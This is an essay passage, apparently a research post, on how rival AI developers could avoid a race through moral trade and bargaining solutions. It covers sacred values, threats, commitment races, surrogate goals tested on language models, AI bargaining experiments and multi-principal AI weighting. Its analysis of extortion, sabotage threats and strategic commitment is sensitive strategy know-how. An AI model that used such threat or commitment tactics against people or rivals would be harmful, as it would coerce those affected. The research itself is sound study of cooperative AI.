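Governments and charities already make deals of this kind. Pelc cites a 1987 agreement in which Conservation International, an environmental charity, bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon in return. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. Both sides may value the forest, but to different degrees.

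Moral trade has a difficulty that is rare in ordinary trade, because Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have given up meat anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and thinks that contract law cannot supply it. Calder might never have intended to use the Milky Way, in which case Northgate would gain nothing from the deal. Ord also mentions a perverse incentive, since someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat hoping others will pay him to stop. A developer could likewise invent an alarming plan in order to be compensated for dropping it, which comes close to making a threat.

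### Opposed aims

Two sides may have room for a deal even when their values seem completely opposed. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end most of that suffering, even if this means eliminating most habitats. Each side values its own victory at 100 and its rival's at 0. If both are equally likely to win, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

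Tomasik suggests that the welfarists could settle for removing 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those that matter least to the ecologists, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots or simulated animals that cannot suffer. If the ecologists consider this about 60% as good as victory, each side gets about 60% of the value of victory for certain, instead of an expected 50%.

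The figures are only illustrative, but the deal requires that the ecologists care more about some animals than others and that their priorities not simply mirror the welfarists'. If they minded each removal exactly as much as the welfarists welcomed it, removing 60% would leave the ecologists with 40, and they would rather race. Tomasik expects room for compromise whenever two sets of values are not polar opposites.

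Opponents who disagree completely about one issue can also trade if they agree about something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead.

This can work even if both are biased in favour of their own side. Suppose each thinks its own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each then believes the two donations together are worth as much as $500 to its own campaign. The alternative is $2,000 for Oxfam, so each should agree if it thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to its campaign. Even someone who thought the opposing campaign useless should agree if they thought Oxfam was more than half as good as their own campaign, because the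 deal doubles the money.

People seldom make such deals, however. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge offered to pair donations intended for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before any trades took place, and Ord presumes this was because of unresolved legal questions. Tomasik suggests that such deals are also rare because each side may overrate its own campaign, donors may give to show loyalty, and organisations on either side of the abortion debate provide other services that the other side's work does not cancel out.

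No compromise can benefit both developers if their values are exactly opposed and they agree about the probabilities. If Northgate's utility were always 100 minus Calder's, any agreement that raised Calder's expected utility by 10 would lower Northgate's by 10. They would not even share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, since any outcome that was terrible for Calder would be excellent for Northgate. The only deal that could appeal to both would be a bet, and only if their beliefs differed. Few real rivals are this opposed. Calder and Northgate disagree about empty galaxies, but both would presumably be sorry to see everyone on Earth killed.

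### When a blend satisfies nobody

Parties who want the same resources for different uses have less to exchange. If both have linear utility and neither prefers one galaxy to another, then whenever a galaxy changes hands, one party loses as large a share of its ideal future as the other gains. Both can gain only if some single use of a galaxy serves them both. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society that is very blissful and very wise.

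Such a hybrid has to be good enough by both parties' standards. If it gave each party 90% of what it could ideally get from a galaxy, using every galaxy this way would be much better than an even split, which gives each party 50%. If it gave each only 40%, they should divide the galaxies instead. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that trading like this can at most double what two equal parties with linear utility get. A hundred parties could gain far more in principle, but they would need something close to ideal by a hundred different standards.

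Similar values do not necessarily make a hybrid easier to find. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but disagree about which deity to worship. Their goals cannot be combined, and either of them could probably strike a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

Some parties would rather gamble on getting everything than accept an even split. Tomasik considers someone who thinks that the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. To this person, a 50% chance of controlling all available matter, M, is worth M²/2, while a guaranteed half is worth (M/2)² = M²/4, so the gamble is worth twice as much as the compromise. Tomasik thinks such views are rare. Calder might hold such a view if its ideal were a single vast mind instead of many separate ones.

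Parties like these can still agree to let chance decide. Ord describes two people choosing how to spend an afternoon. They would achieve more by working together, but each slightly prefers working alone to joining the other's project. Suppose that working alone is worth 10 to each, and that working together is worth 30 to the one whose project they choose and 8 to the other. Neither will give way, but a coin toss is worth 19 on average to each. For Calder and Northgate, a coin toss for control of one safe AI would be safer than a race, and they would not have to blend their aims. The loser would have to honour the result.

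### Trade in place of full agreement

In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that trade is a likelier route to a very good future than everyone coming to share the same values. They think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so people would have to agree in great detail to reach one by consensus. Even two people who both wanted as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

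They doubt that superintelligent advisers would settle such questions. People would start from different beliefs and reflect in different ways, and many might not want to act on what they learned. An objective moral truth, if there is one, may seem so alien that few people would follow it, and without one, nothing would guide everyone to the same detailed view.

Trade could succeed with much less agreement. Some minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, would have to reach the right moral view and care enough to act on it. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly conventional society, and a small group wants the greatest total wellbeing. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted.

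MacAskill and Moorhouse consider such deals the most likely way to reach a mostly great future, "but only under the right conditions". The parties need contracts they can rely on, which superintelligence might make possible. Power must not be so concentrated that nobody with the right view has anything to trade, and a majority must not ban what a minority values most. Threats have to be rare, because even a few that are carried out could outweigh the gains. The views also have to be compatible, which is least likely when several of them are linear in resources. In that case, how much the holders of each view control before trading starts matters most.

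These conditions limit MacAskill and Moorhouse's optimism. MacAskill had earlier estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments for convergence and trade raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. These arguments also give only limited support to a pact between two developers. If Calder and Northgate divided everything between themselves, their deal would serve two moral views, which might not include the one MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for.

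### Goods that many people value a little

Large numbers of people can gain from another kind of bargain, in which they jointly fund a moral public good. This is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, but that nobody values enough to pay for alone. In *Moral public goods are a big deal*, Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Everyone has linear utility and values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good.

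If everyone acts alone, they all choose simulations, which are worth 1,000 points to each owner. If they all switch to the shared good, each person gets 1 point from each of a million galaxies, or 1,000,000 points. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, without having become less selfish.

If N people each value their private good k times as much as the shared one, switching from private goods to the shared one multiplies what each gets by N/k, so the bargain works only if N exceeds k. With two equal parties, each must value the shared good more than half as much as its own project. Calder and Northgate could jointly fund protection against extinction, but they would probably find little else to fund together. Forethought tentatively concludes that it's better to distribute power widely, as long as people can coordinate.

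Coordination is difficult because each person would do even better by letting the others contribute. Someone who kept their simulations while everyone else switched would get 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999 points. Governments solve this problem with taxes. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts work instead, but now finds the problem surprisingly hard to escape. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good so that they could avoid contributing to it.

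The result also depends on people's preferences. People today rarely give a much larger share of their income to charity when they learn that charities are far more effective than they had thought. If they keep spending a fixed share on moral causes however much good the money does, coordination will not increase that share. With some other preferences, a single ruler whose private wants were soon satisfied would spend more on shared goods than a large population would. If everyone came to want exactly the same things, or if their wants had nothing in common, there would be no such bargain to make.

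People could also agree to fund something worthless. One of Forethought's examples is leaving large parts of space as nature preserves, which is close to what Northgate wants.

### Values that forbid exchange

Some people refuse to trade certain things at all. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that its members may not weigh it against ordinary goods such as money.

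In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital administrator. In some versions, he could either pay $1 million for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. In others, he had one liver and had to choose between two dying boys. Readers' outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 5.41 when he spent the money on the hospital and 2.45 when he saved the boy. When he chose between two boys, it averaged about 3.8 whichever he saved. Thinking about the decision for a long time made readers angrier at him if money was involved, even if he saved the boy in the end, but less angry if he was choosing between two lives.

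In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed compromise over land, Jerusalem or the refugees' right of return. About 80% of the refugees, 54% of the students and 46% of the settlers rejected any trade over these issues, however much it would benefit their people.

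Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one set for settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third instead added that the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

Material benefits such as money made the deals more acceptable to participants who merely had a strong preference against compromise. The same benefits made those who held the issue sacred angrier and more supportive of violence. A symbolic concession by the other side reduced the odds of intense support for violence among these settlers by three-quarters, and roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students. It did not make participants more confident that the deal would work.

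Even a recent issue can become a sacred value. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes research by Dehghani and colleagues which found that Iran's nuclear programme had become one, and that offering material incentives to give it up might backfire. Developers could come to feel the same way about human nature or digital minds. If Northgate did, Calder might make more progress by giving up one of its own principles than by offering more galaxies.

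But sacred values may be less rigid than people claim. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, note that most of the evidence comes from low-stakes settings, and argue that deference to such values must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can devote unlimited resources to every sacred cause. Ginges and colleagues chose people with a great deal at stake, but the deals were imaginary, so participants gave up nothing by rejecting them. *The price of your soul* reports an experiment that offered people up to $100 in real money to sign away statements of their values. Most refused to sell at least some of them, although signing did not bind them to anything.

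Pelc's evidence is more encouraging for trade. In two surveys of about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, large majorities were open to deals in which political opponents redirect their donations to a neutral cause. Most accepted such deals even over abortion, though fewer than over party politics, and people with strong views were less willing. Respondents worried most that the other side wouldn't keep its word, and after that they were uncomfortable trading in beliefs. These results come from an early draft and measure only stated attitudes, and the founders of an AI company may well be more like the people with strong views than the average respondent.

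Even a developer that would never trade away a sacred value has to consider whether a race could lead to its violation. Suppose Northgate holds it sacred that people on Earth remain human. Northgate would not agree to change them in exchange for any number of galaxies, but if Calder won a race, it might be able to change them without Northgate's consent. Northgate could therefore prefer a treaty that protected Earth and gave Calder almost everything else to a race that Northgate had a 90% chance of winning, unless it thought it wrong to bargain with Calder at all. A treaty would be much harder to reach if Calder had a sacred value that required the opposite, for instance that nobody may leave any planet, including Earth, in the hands of beings less happy than those who could replace them.

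## How would the parties settle the terms?

If one deal would leave both rivals better off, many others usually would too. In Forethought's example of an evenly matched race, both powers would prefer any division that gives each of them between 100 and 9,900 units to racing. Each would like a share near the top of that range. If they cannot agree on a division, they race, although almost every deal they turned down would have been better for both.

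A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement out of the many that would benefit everyone. Several such rules are reasonable, and they often pick different agreements.

### Three rules and one example

Suppose Calder and Northgate are dividing the resources of the future, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Calder receives a share x, and its utility is also x, because it values every galaxy equally. Northgate receives the remaining 1 − x. Its utility is √(1 − x), so it values each additional galaxy less than the one before.

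The Nash solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains. A party's gain is its utility under the agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point, which is zero here. The product is therefore x√(1 − x), which is largest when 2(1 − x) = x, so Calder gets two-thirds.

The 1975 Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Either developer could get a utility of 1 by taking everything, so the rule requires x = √(1 − x), which makes Calder's share about 0.618.

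A simpler rule is to maximise the plain sum of utilities, x + √(1 − x). The sum is largest when √(1 − x) = ½, so Calder gets 0.75.

| Rule | Calder's share | Northgate's share | Northgate's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.577 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 |
| Plain sum | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Northgate gets less than half under all three rules, because even a modest share gives it much of the utility it could ever have. A developer whose utility never levels off gets more under these rules than one that is easier to satisfy.

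The plain sum has a serious defect as a rule for rivals, because utility has no natural unit. If Northgate doubled all its utility figures, it would still have the same preferences and accept the same risks. But the sum would become x + 2√(1 − x), which is largest when x is zero, so Calder would get nothing. The other two rules would give the same shares as before.

The parties could first put their utilities on a common scale, but this can still leave one of them worse off than with no deal. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a study of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, gives an example. The parties adjust their utilities for how widely they vary and then maximise the sum, which leaves one party with −1 when it would have had 0 without a deal.

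The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions satisfy many of the same axioms. Both select a deal that can't be improved for one party without hurting another, and that leaves no party worse off than having no deal. Both also treat the parties alike and don't depend on the scale used to measure each party's utility. They differ in how the selected deal changes when the available options change.

The Nash solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing options the parties would not have chosen should not change their choice. If a law barred any agreement that gives Calder more than 70%, Calder's Nash share would still be 0.667. Its Kalai-Smorodinsky share would fall from 0.618 to about 0.497, because that share depends on the most Calder could get, which would fall from 1 to 0.7.

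The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead satisfies individual monotonicity, which says that a party should not lose when new options appear that leave its rival's best possible outcome unchanged. Suppose the developers can give everything to one of them (worth 1 to that developer and 0 to the other), adopt a compromise worth 0.75 to each, or draw lots among these options. Both rules pick the compromise. An invention then allows an arrangement worth 1 to Calder and 0.7 to Northgate. The Nash solution moves to it because 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75, so Northgate drops from 0.75 to 0.7 even though the invention only added options. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give each about 0.77.

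Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, partly because models of actual haggling tend to lead to it. In the most common of these, the parties take turns making offers, with some chance after each refusal that the talks break down. As this chance approaches zero, the agreement approaches the Nash solution.

Treutlein also considers three parties, two of whom have exactly the same aims. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives this pair half of the gains from cooperating, and the Nash solution gives it two-thirds. Treutlein thinks two-thirds is right because there are two of them. Among AI developers, rewarding numbers this way could be a drawback, because Calder might split into two companies with the same values to claim a larger share.

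### When each side has its own idea of fairness

If Calder insists on its Nash share of 0.667 and Northgate insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 0.382, their demands add up to 1.049, which is more than there is to divide. If neither gives way, both get nothing. If each insisted on the other principle instead, their demands would add up to 0.951, leaving about 5% unclaimed. The deal fails in the first case because each developer insists on the principle that gives it more, as one would expect of self-interested parties.

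*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the same two solutions as an example of how cooperation can break down even if both sides know each other's payoffs exactly. With better information, Calder would know what Northgate wants, but neither of them would know which standard is fair.

Simpler choices can cause the same trouble. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option pays 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, and the other pays 2 to each. The first option has the larger total, while the second is better for whoever gets less. Tossing a coin between them gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product. Each choice follows a reasonable principle, but players who follow different principles may fail to match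 and get nothing.

People raised in different societies also seem to bargain by different standards. Torges cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers by Western university students usually ranged from 42% to 48%, compared with 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Torges suggests that separately trained AIs could differ similarly.

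### How the fallback changes the deal

Now suppose both developers have linear utility. A race has a 20% chance of destroying everything. If it doesn't, Calder has a 70% chance of winning and Northgate has a 30% chance, and the loser gets nothing. Without an agreement, Calder expects 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the future and Northgate expects 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

The deal avoids the 0.20 that Calder and Northgate would otherwise expect to lose to a catastrophe. The Nash solution gives each of them half of this gain, which brings Calder to 0.66 and Northgate to 0.34. Maximizing the sum of their payoffs would not settle the division, because every division adds up to 1.

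More generally, if the parties' fallbacks are worth a and b, the first party's Nash share is

a + (1 − a − b)/2 = ½ + (a − b)/2.

The split depends only on the difference between the two fallbacks, so Calder has a reason to keep racing until it signs. If it raised its chance of winning from 70% to 80%, its share of the deal would rise from 0.66 to 0.74. If the chance of catastrophe were 50% instead of 20%, Northgate's share would rise from 0.34 to 0.40, because a more dangerous race makes Calder's lead less valuable. The developer that is behind could therefore gain by making the race more dangerous, or by making it look more dangerous.

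The terms also depend on when the parties negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, consider people who want some goods only up to a point but would always like more of others. In a Nash bargain today, such people might be content with the goods they want only in limited amounts. Once they were very rich, they would already have those goods and would be much harder to satisfy.

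### Threats and early commitments

A party can also gain under the formula by making threats. Suppose Calder can commit itself to sabotaging Northgate if the talks fail. The sabotage would lower Northgate's fallback from 0.24 to 0.04 and Calder's own from 0.56 to 0.50. Calder's Nash share then rises from 0.66 to 0.73. If both parties have linear utility, a party increases its share with any threat that would hurt its rival more than itself.

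In 1953 Nash proposed a version of his bargaining solution in which the parties first choose their threats and then bargain from the resulting disagreement point. The threatened party can end up worse off than if nobody had bargained. In an example from Treutlein, two parties who simply look after themselves get 3 each, and the Nash solution from that starting point gives them 4 each. But one of them can threaten an action that would lower its own payoff by 1 and its rival's by 6. With that threat as the fallback, the Nash solution gives the threatener 4.75 and its rival only 2.5.

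A party can also gain by committing itself to a demand. Calder's fallback is 0.56 and Northgate's is 0.24, so Northgate should accept anything above 0.24. If Calder visibly and irrevocably commits itself to refusing less than 0.75, Northgate does better by accepting 0.25 than by racing. If Northgate commits first, it can likewise demand 0.43. Whoever commits first takes nearly all of the surplus, which creates a commitment race: each side has reason to commit quickly, before it knows much about the other. If both commit at about the same time, their demands add up to 1.18, and they end up in the development race that both wanted to avoid.

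Superhuman bargaining skill would not necessarily prevent negotiations from failing. Torges points out that training could give two AIs different initial beliefs about what other agents are like, and that both sets of beliefs could be reasonable. One AI might then make a threat it intends to carry out, and the other might mistake it for a bluff.

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that extortion could cancel the gains from trade. In their example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Carrying out threats could also do far more harm than a similar amount of trade does good, because many moral views give bad things more weight than good things, and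 some bad things may take fewer resources to create.

Extortion does damage even if nobody carries out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could therefore lose most of their resources to those who are willing. They say they have not studied the problem closely and that little has been written about it publicly, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

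### Proposed remedies

A developer could build an AI that never gives in to threats. If everyone knew this, they would have little reason to threaten it. Treutlein finds it reasonable that rational agents would refuse to give in, and would therefore not treat a threatened outcome as the disagreement point. But if someone misjudged the AI and carried out a threat, it would still do its full harm. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a threat. If Calder says that it will race unless it gets 70%, it may be threatening Northgate or just describing what will happen without a deal. An AI that accepted every offer would avoid conflict, but Torges notes that other parties could easily exploit it.

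A surrogate goal is meant to make threats less harmful without making them less effective. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI whose owner makes it care as much about a rival burning $100 of the rival's own money as about the rival spending $100 to attack the owner. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the AI refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing.

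A surrogate goal works only if the rival believes that the AI cares about it as much as about its original goal. Even then, the rival has no particular reason to choose the harmless threat, so Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the AI could also be slightly less willing to give in to the harmful one. A surrogate goal also doesn't prevent successful extortion, since the AI gives in as often as before.

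Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea in 101 scenarios on older language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but a three-step procedure worked much better. The model checked whether it faced a surrogate threat, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version in a separate session without seeing the original. With this procedure, models responded to surrogate threats much as they normally responded to ordinary ones, and their behaviour in other situations changed little. However, the models could only give in or refuse, and each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary equivalent, which would often not be true in a dispute between developers.

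Parties can handle incompatible commitments through renegotiation. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals. The first time slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. Each assistant expects the other to give in to an unconditional demand, so both demand their own principal's favourite slot and no meeting takes place. If each could read the other's code, they could add an instruction to switch to the third slot whenever their demands clash.

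DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what the parties believe, such an instruction never makes a party worse off by its own expectations. One assumption is that the other side will not punish a party for being willing to renegotiate. They also prove that renegotiation can guarantee each party at least as much as it would get from the Pareto-optimal outcome that is worst for it. When developers are dividing resources, that outcome may give everything to the rival, so the guarantee is only that neither will do worse than if it had surrendered. That is still valuable if the alternative is a war worse than surrender. The proofs also assume that each party can read the other's program exactly, which is far from true of today's AIs.

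MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented the worst threats, or that such a system would be stable.

### What happens when AIs bargain

Early experiments by Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when AIs have different standards of fairness. They trained simple learning agents in pairs, then had agents from different pairs play each other. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, these agents usually cooperated. In games where each player preferred a different form of cooperation, they did somewhat worse if they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse if they did not.

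In one of these games, two players moved around a grid collecting coins. They had to work together to take some of the coins, and doing so produced the largest total but favoured one player. Agents that aimed for equality sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a coin alone, while agents that aimed only for the largest total did not. Two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82, on a scale where 0 meant a complete failure to cooperate and 1 meant the best result by either standard. The score was 0.12 when one agent maximised the total and the other aimed for equality. Some agents treated behaviour that was fair by the other's standard as cheating and punished it.

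Stastny and colleagues then built flexible agents, which could switch to the other player's standard. When one of them met an agent that maximised the total, the score was 0.69. But a flexible agent ends up following a stubborn agent's standard, so a developer that expects others to build flexible agents has a reason to build a stubborn one. The agents also knew each other's payoffs, whereas real developers could lie about what they want.

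More recent experiments use language models, which usually reach agreement more easily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Manning et al., 2025) compared 216 people, several language models, and statistical agents designed for the task. The language models made cautious, generous offers, which other language models usually accepted. People gained about as much overall as the language models, but their offers followed norms of fairness and were refused more often. The statistical agents gained the most, even though the others often refused their aggressive offers. Developers who wanted to win might therefore train their AIs not to be generous.

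Language models often reach poor agreements. In the 160 buying and selling tasks of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Claude reached a deal that was Pareto-optimal or close to it 21.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 14.5%. For each model, only about 8% of deals were both efficient and fair. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get a better deal. The opening offers largely determined the result, so Calder or Northgate would gain an advantage by opening with an extreme demand.

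Bargainers are less likely to agree when they are aggressive. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), agents negotiating with each other in traffic reached a deal in 69.4% of 1,080 trials. They generally agreed more often when their instructions stressed fairness than when both were told to be aggressive. The conflict escalated in every trial without a deal, but in only 2.7% of those with one.

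However, telling an AI to be fair may not produce the intended kind of fairness. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) describes agents that negotiated while following different ethical frameworks. An agent assigned to one framework did not consistently get the best results by that framework's measure. Calder and Northgate could agree on the Nash solution and tell both their AIs to use it, but the AIs might still bargain by some other standard.

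These experiments all had low stakes, and none of the agents could do anything like start a war or sabotage a rival's project. They show that a shared standard makes agreement easier and that language models do not reliably find good deals, but they provide little evidence about how AIs that are much more capable would handle a serious threat.

### Would developers settle more easily than their AIs?

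Torges argues that developers should settle these problems themselves rather than leave them to future AIs, even though those AIs should be much better at solving them. By the time two advanced AIs meet, training may already have given them firm and incompatible ideas about acceptable deals. Any rule that could settle their dispute would favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the rule. A further rule for settling that disagreement would raise the same problem.

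Developers have an advantage over AIs that know which bargaining rule favours them. Developers are unsure what they will want in the future, which rule they would prefer, and what each rule would lead to, but they can be much surer that conflict would be terrible. Suppose that one rule would eventually give one developer 60 points and the other 40, that a second rule would do the reverse, and that having no rule would give each 10. Two AIs that knew which rule favoured which side would have 20 points to argue over. A developer that was only 55% sure that the first rule favoured it would expect 51 points from that rule and 49 from the other. By holding out for the first rule, it would gain only 2 points in expectation, and it could lose about 40 if the talks failed.

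Torges thinks ordinary human biases would help too, because people tend to care more about avoiding a disaster than about getting the largest possible share. Torges also cites the political scientist Oran Young, who observed that negotiators have more reason to explore the possible deals together when they do not know the full range. If they know exactly what is possible, they start manoeuvring for the deal that suits them best.

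Developers may waste a great deal if they make an agreement in ignorance. Torges accepts that they might settle for terms far worse than the best available. This would matter most to a developer like Calder, for which losing any galaxy is serious.

The argument also depends on the developers not knowing which terms would favour them. But Calder can already tell that its wants have no natural limit, and Northgate can tell that its wants level off. Between the rules in the earlier example, Calder would favour the plain sum and Northgate the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, however little they knew about future technology. Either developer could also ask a capable AI which terms would serve it best, and a better answer would leave less of the ignorance that helps them agree.

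## How could one AI act for principals who disagree?

Once Calder and Northgate have settled their terms, they may decide to build a joint system. They cannot foresee every decision it will face, so they need a general rule for weighing one developer's interests against the other's. A simple rule is enough if they have the same beliefs about the world. If they don't, both can expect to do better under a rule that favours whichever developer predicts events more accurately.

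### Fixed weights

Critch and Russell start from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which applies to principals with shared beliefs. In the form they use, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of the principals' utilities,

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

for some fixed weights, which add up to 1 and cannot be negative. (If one weight is zero, the machine must still avoid hurting that principal for no reason.)

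The developers could then negotiate over a single number. If Calder's weight is 0.7 and Northgate's is 0.3, the machine will take one point of utility from Calder whenever this gives Northgate more than about 2.3 points (0.7/0.3). The theorem does not determine the weights or the scale of each utility function, so the developers have to settle both by bargaining.

### Weights that shift

Harsanyi's rule no longer works if the principals have different priors. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal machine must then judge each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs. It must also multiply each starting weight by the probability that the principal gave to what the machine has since observed. At every step, it chooses the action a that maximises

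w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o, a].

Here o is everything the machine has observed so far. P₁(o) is the probability of those observations under the first principal's prior, given the machine's earlier actions. E₁[U₁ | o, a] is the utility that the first principal would expect from action a after seeing o. If both principals gave the observations the same probability, P₁ and P₂ cancel out and the relative weights keep their initial values.

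Suppose the machine will read a signal, either H or T, and then assign one unit of a resource. Calder thinks there is a 90% chance of H, and Northgate thinks there is a 10% chance. Both have linear utility, each wants the resource only for itself, and their starting weights are equal.

| Signal | Calder's new weight | Northgate's new weight | Who gets the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | Calder |
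| T | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | Northgate |

Before the signal arrives, Calder expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 units. Northgate, which is 90% sure of T, also expects 0.9. An even split would give each only 0.5.

With fixed equal weights, the machine would have no reason to choose this policy, because every way of dividing the unit has the same weighted sum. In Critch and Russell's cake example, no fixed weights produce the bet on the cake's colour that Alice and Bob both prefer. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. With equal weights, halving the cake scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15, so the machine always halves it. It does the same whenever both weights are between one-third and two-thirds. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the person with the larger weight.

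Giving the machine its own probability for red would not help. With equal weights, it would still score the bet at 15 whatever that probability was, and reject a policy that both principals want. Economists have known of this problem for decades. A planner with one set of beliefs and one utility function cannot respect every unanimous preference of people whose beliefs differ, unless it serves one of them alone. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) extends the result to planners and individuals who consider many probabilities possible but find some more plausible than others. The planner still has to ignore somebody unless everyone shares a most plausible belief, and even a slight difference is enough to cause this. Critch and Russell's machine avoids the problem because it does not adopt a single set of beliefs.

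Small disagreements can also shift the weights a long way over time. Suppose the machine reads a hundred independent signals, and Calder gives H a 60% chance each time while Northgate gives it 40%. Each H then multiplies the ratio of Calder's weight to Northgate's by 1.5, and each T divides it by 1.5. After 60 H's and 40 T's, the ratio has grown by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. If the two started with equal weights, Northgate now has about 0.03% of the total.

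### Why the rule follows

The proof first shows that the set of expected-utility pairs the machine can achieve is convex. If the machine can achieve two pairs, it can also achieve any pair on the straight line between them by picking at random between the two corresponding policies before it starts. A Pareto-optimal policy gives a pair on the outer boundary of this set, and every pair there maximises some weighted sum w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], where each expectation uses that principal's own beliefs.

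The next step treats the weights as probabilities, as if a hidden coin toss had already decided which principal is right. With probability w₁, the world works as Calder believes and the machine should maximise Calder's utility; with probability w₂, the same holds for Northgate. The expected score is then the weighted sum, so any policy that maximises it is Pareto-optimal for the two developers.

A machine facing a single problem does best by updating its probabilities on what it observes and then choosing the best action from that point on. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the coin landed on Calder's world, given the observation o, is proportional to w₁ × P₁(o). Substituting this into the weighted sum gives the formula.

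Critch notes that the coin is a fiction and that it ties a claim about how the world works to a claim about which values are correct, which philosophers often regard as a mistake. Critch suggests that someone who reasoned this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question. But if Calder gains influence because it predicted H, that is not evidence that happy digital minds are worth creating. The rule takes each principal's values as they are and changes only how much they count, unlike coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more.

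The starting weights also give the developers less control than they might expect. In the signal example, the machine follows the same policy whenever Calder's starting weight is between 10% and 90%. At exactly 90%, giving the unit to either developer after T scores equally well. If the developers wanted Calder to expect 0.95 units and Northgate 0.45, they would have to set Calder's weight to exactly 90% and also tell the machine to split the unit equally after T. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that different weights lead to different results. This would also make it easier to find a policy that both developers prefer to having no agreement.

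### Should the developers accept the bet?

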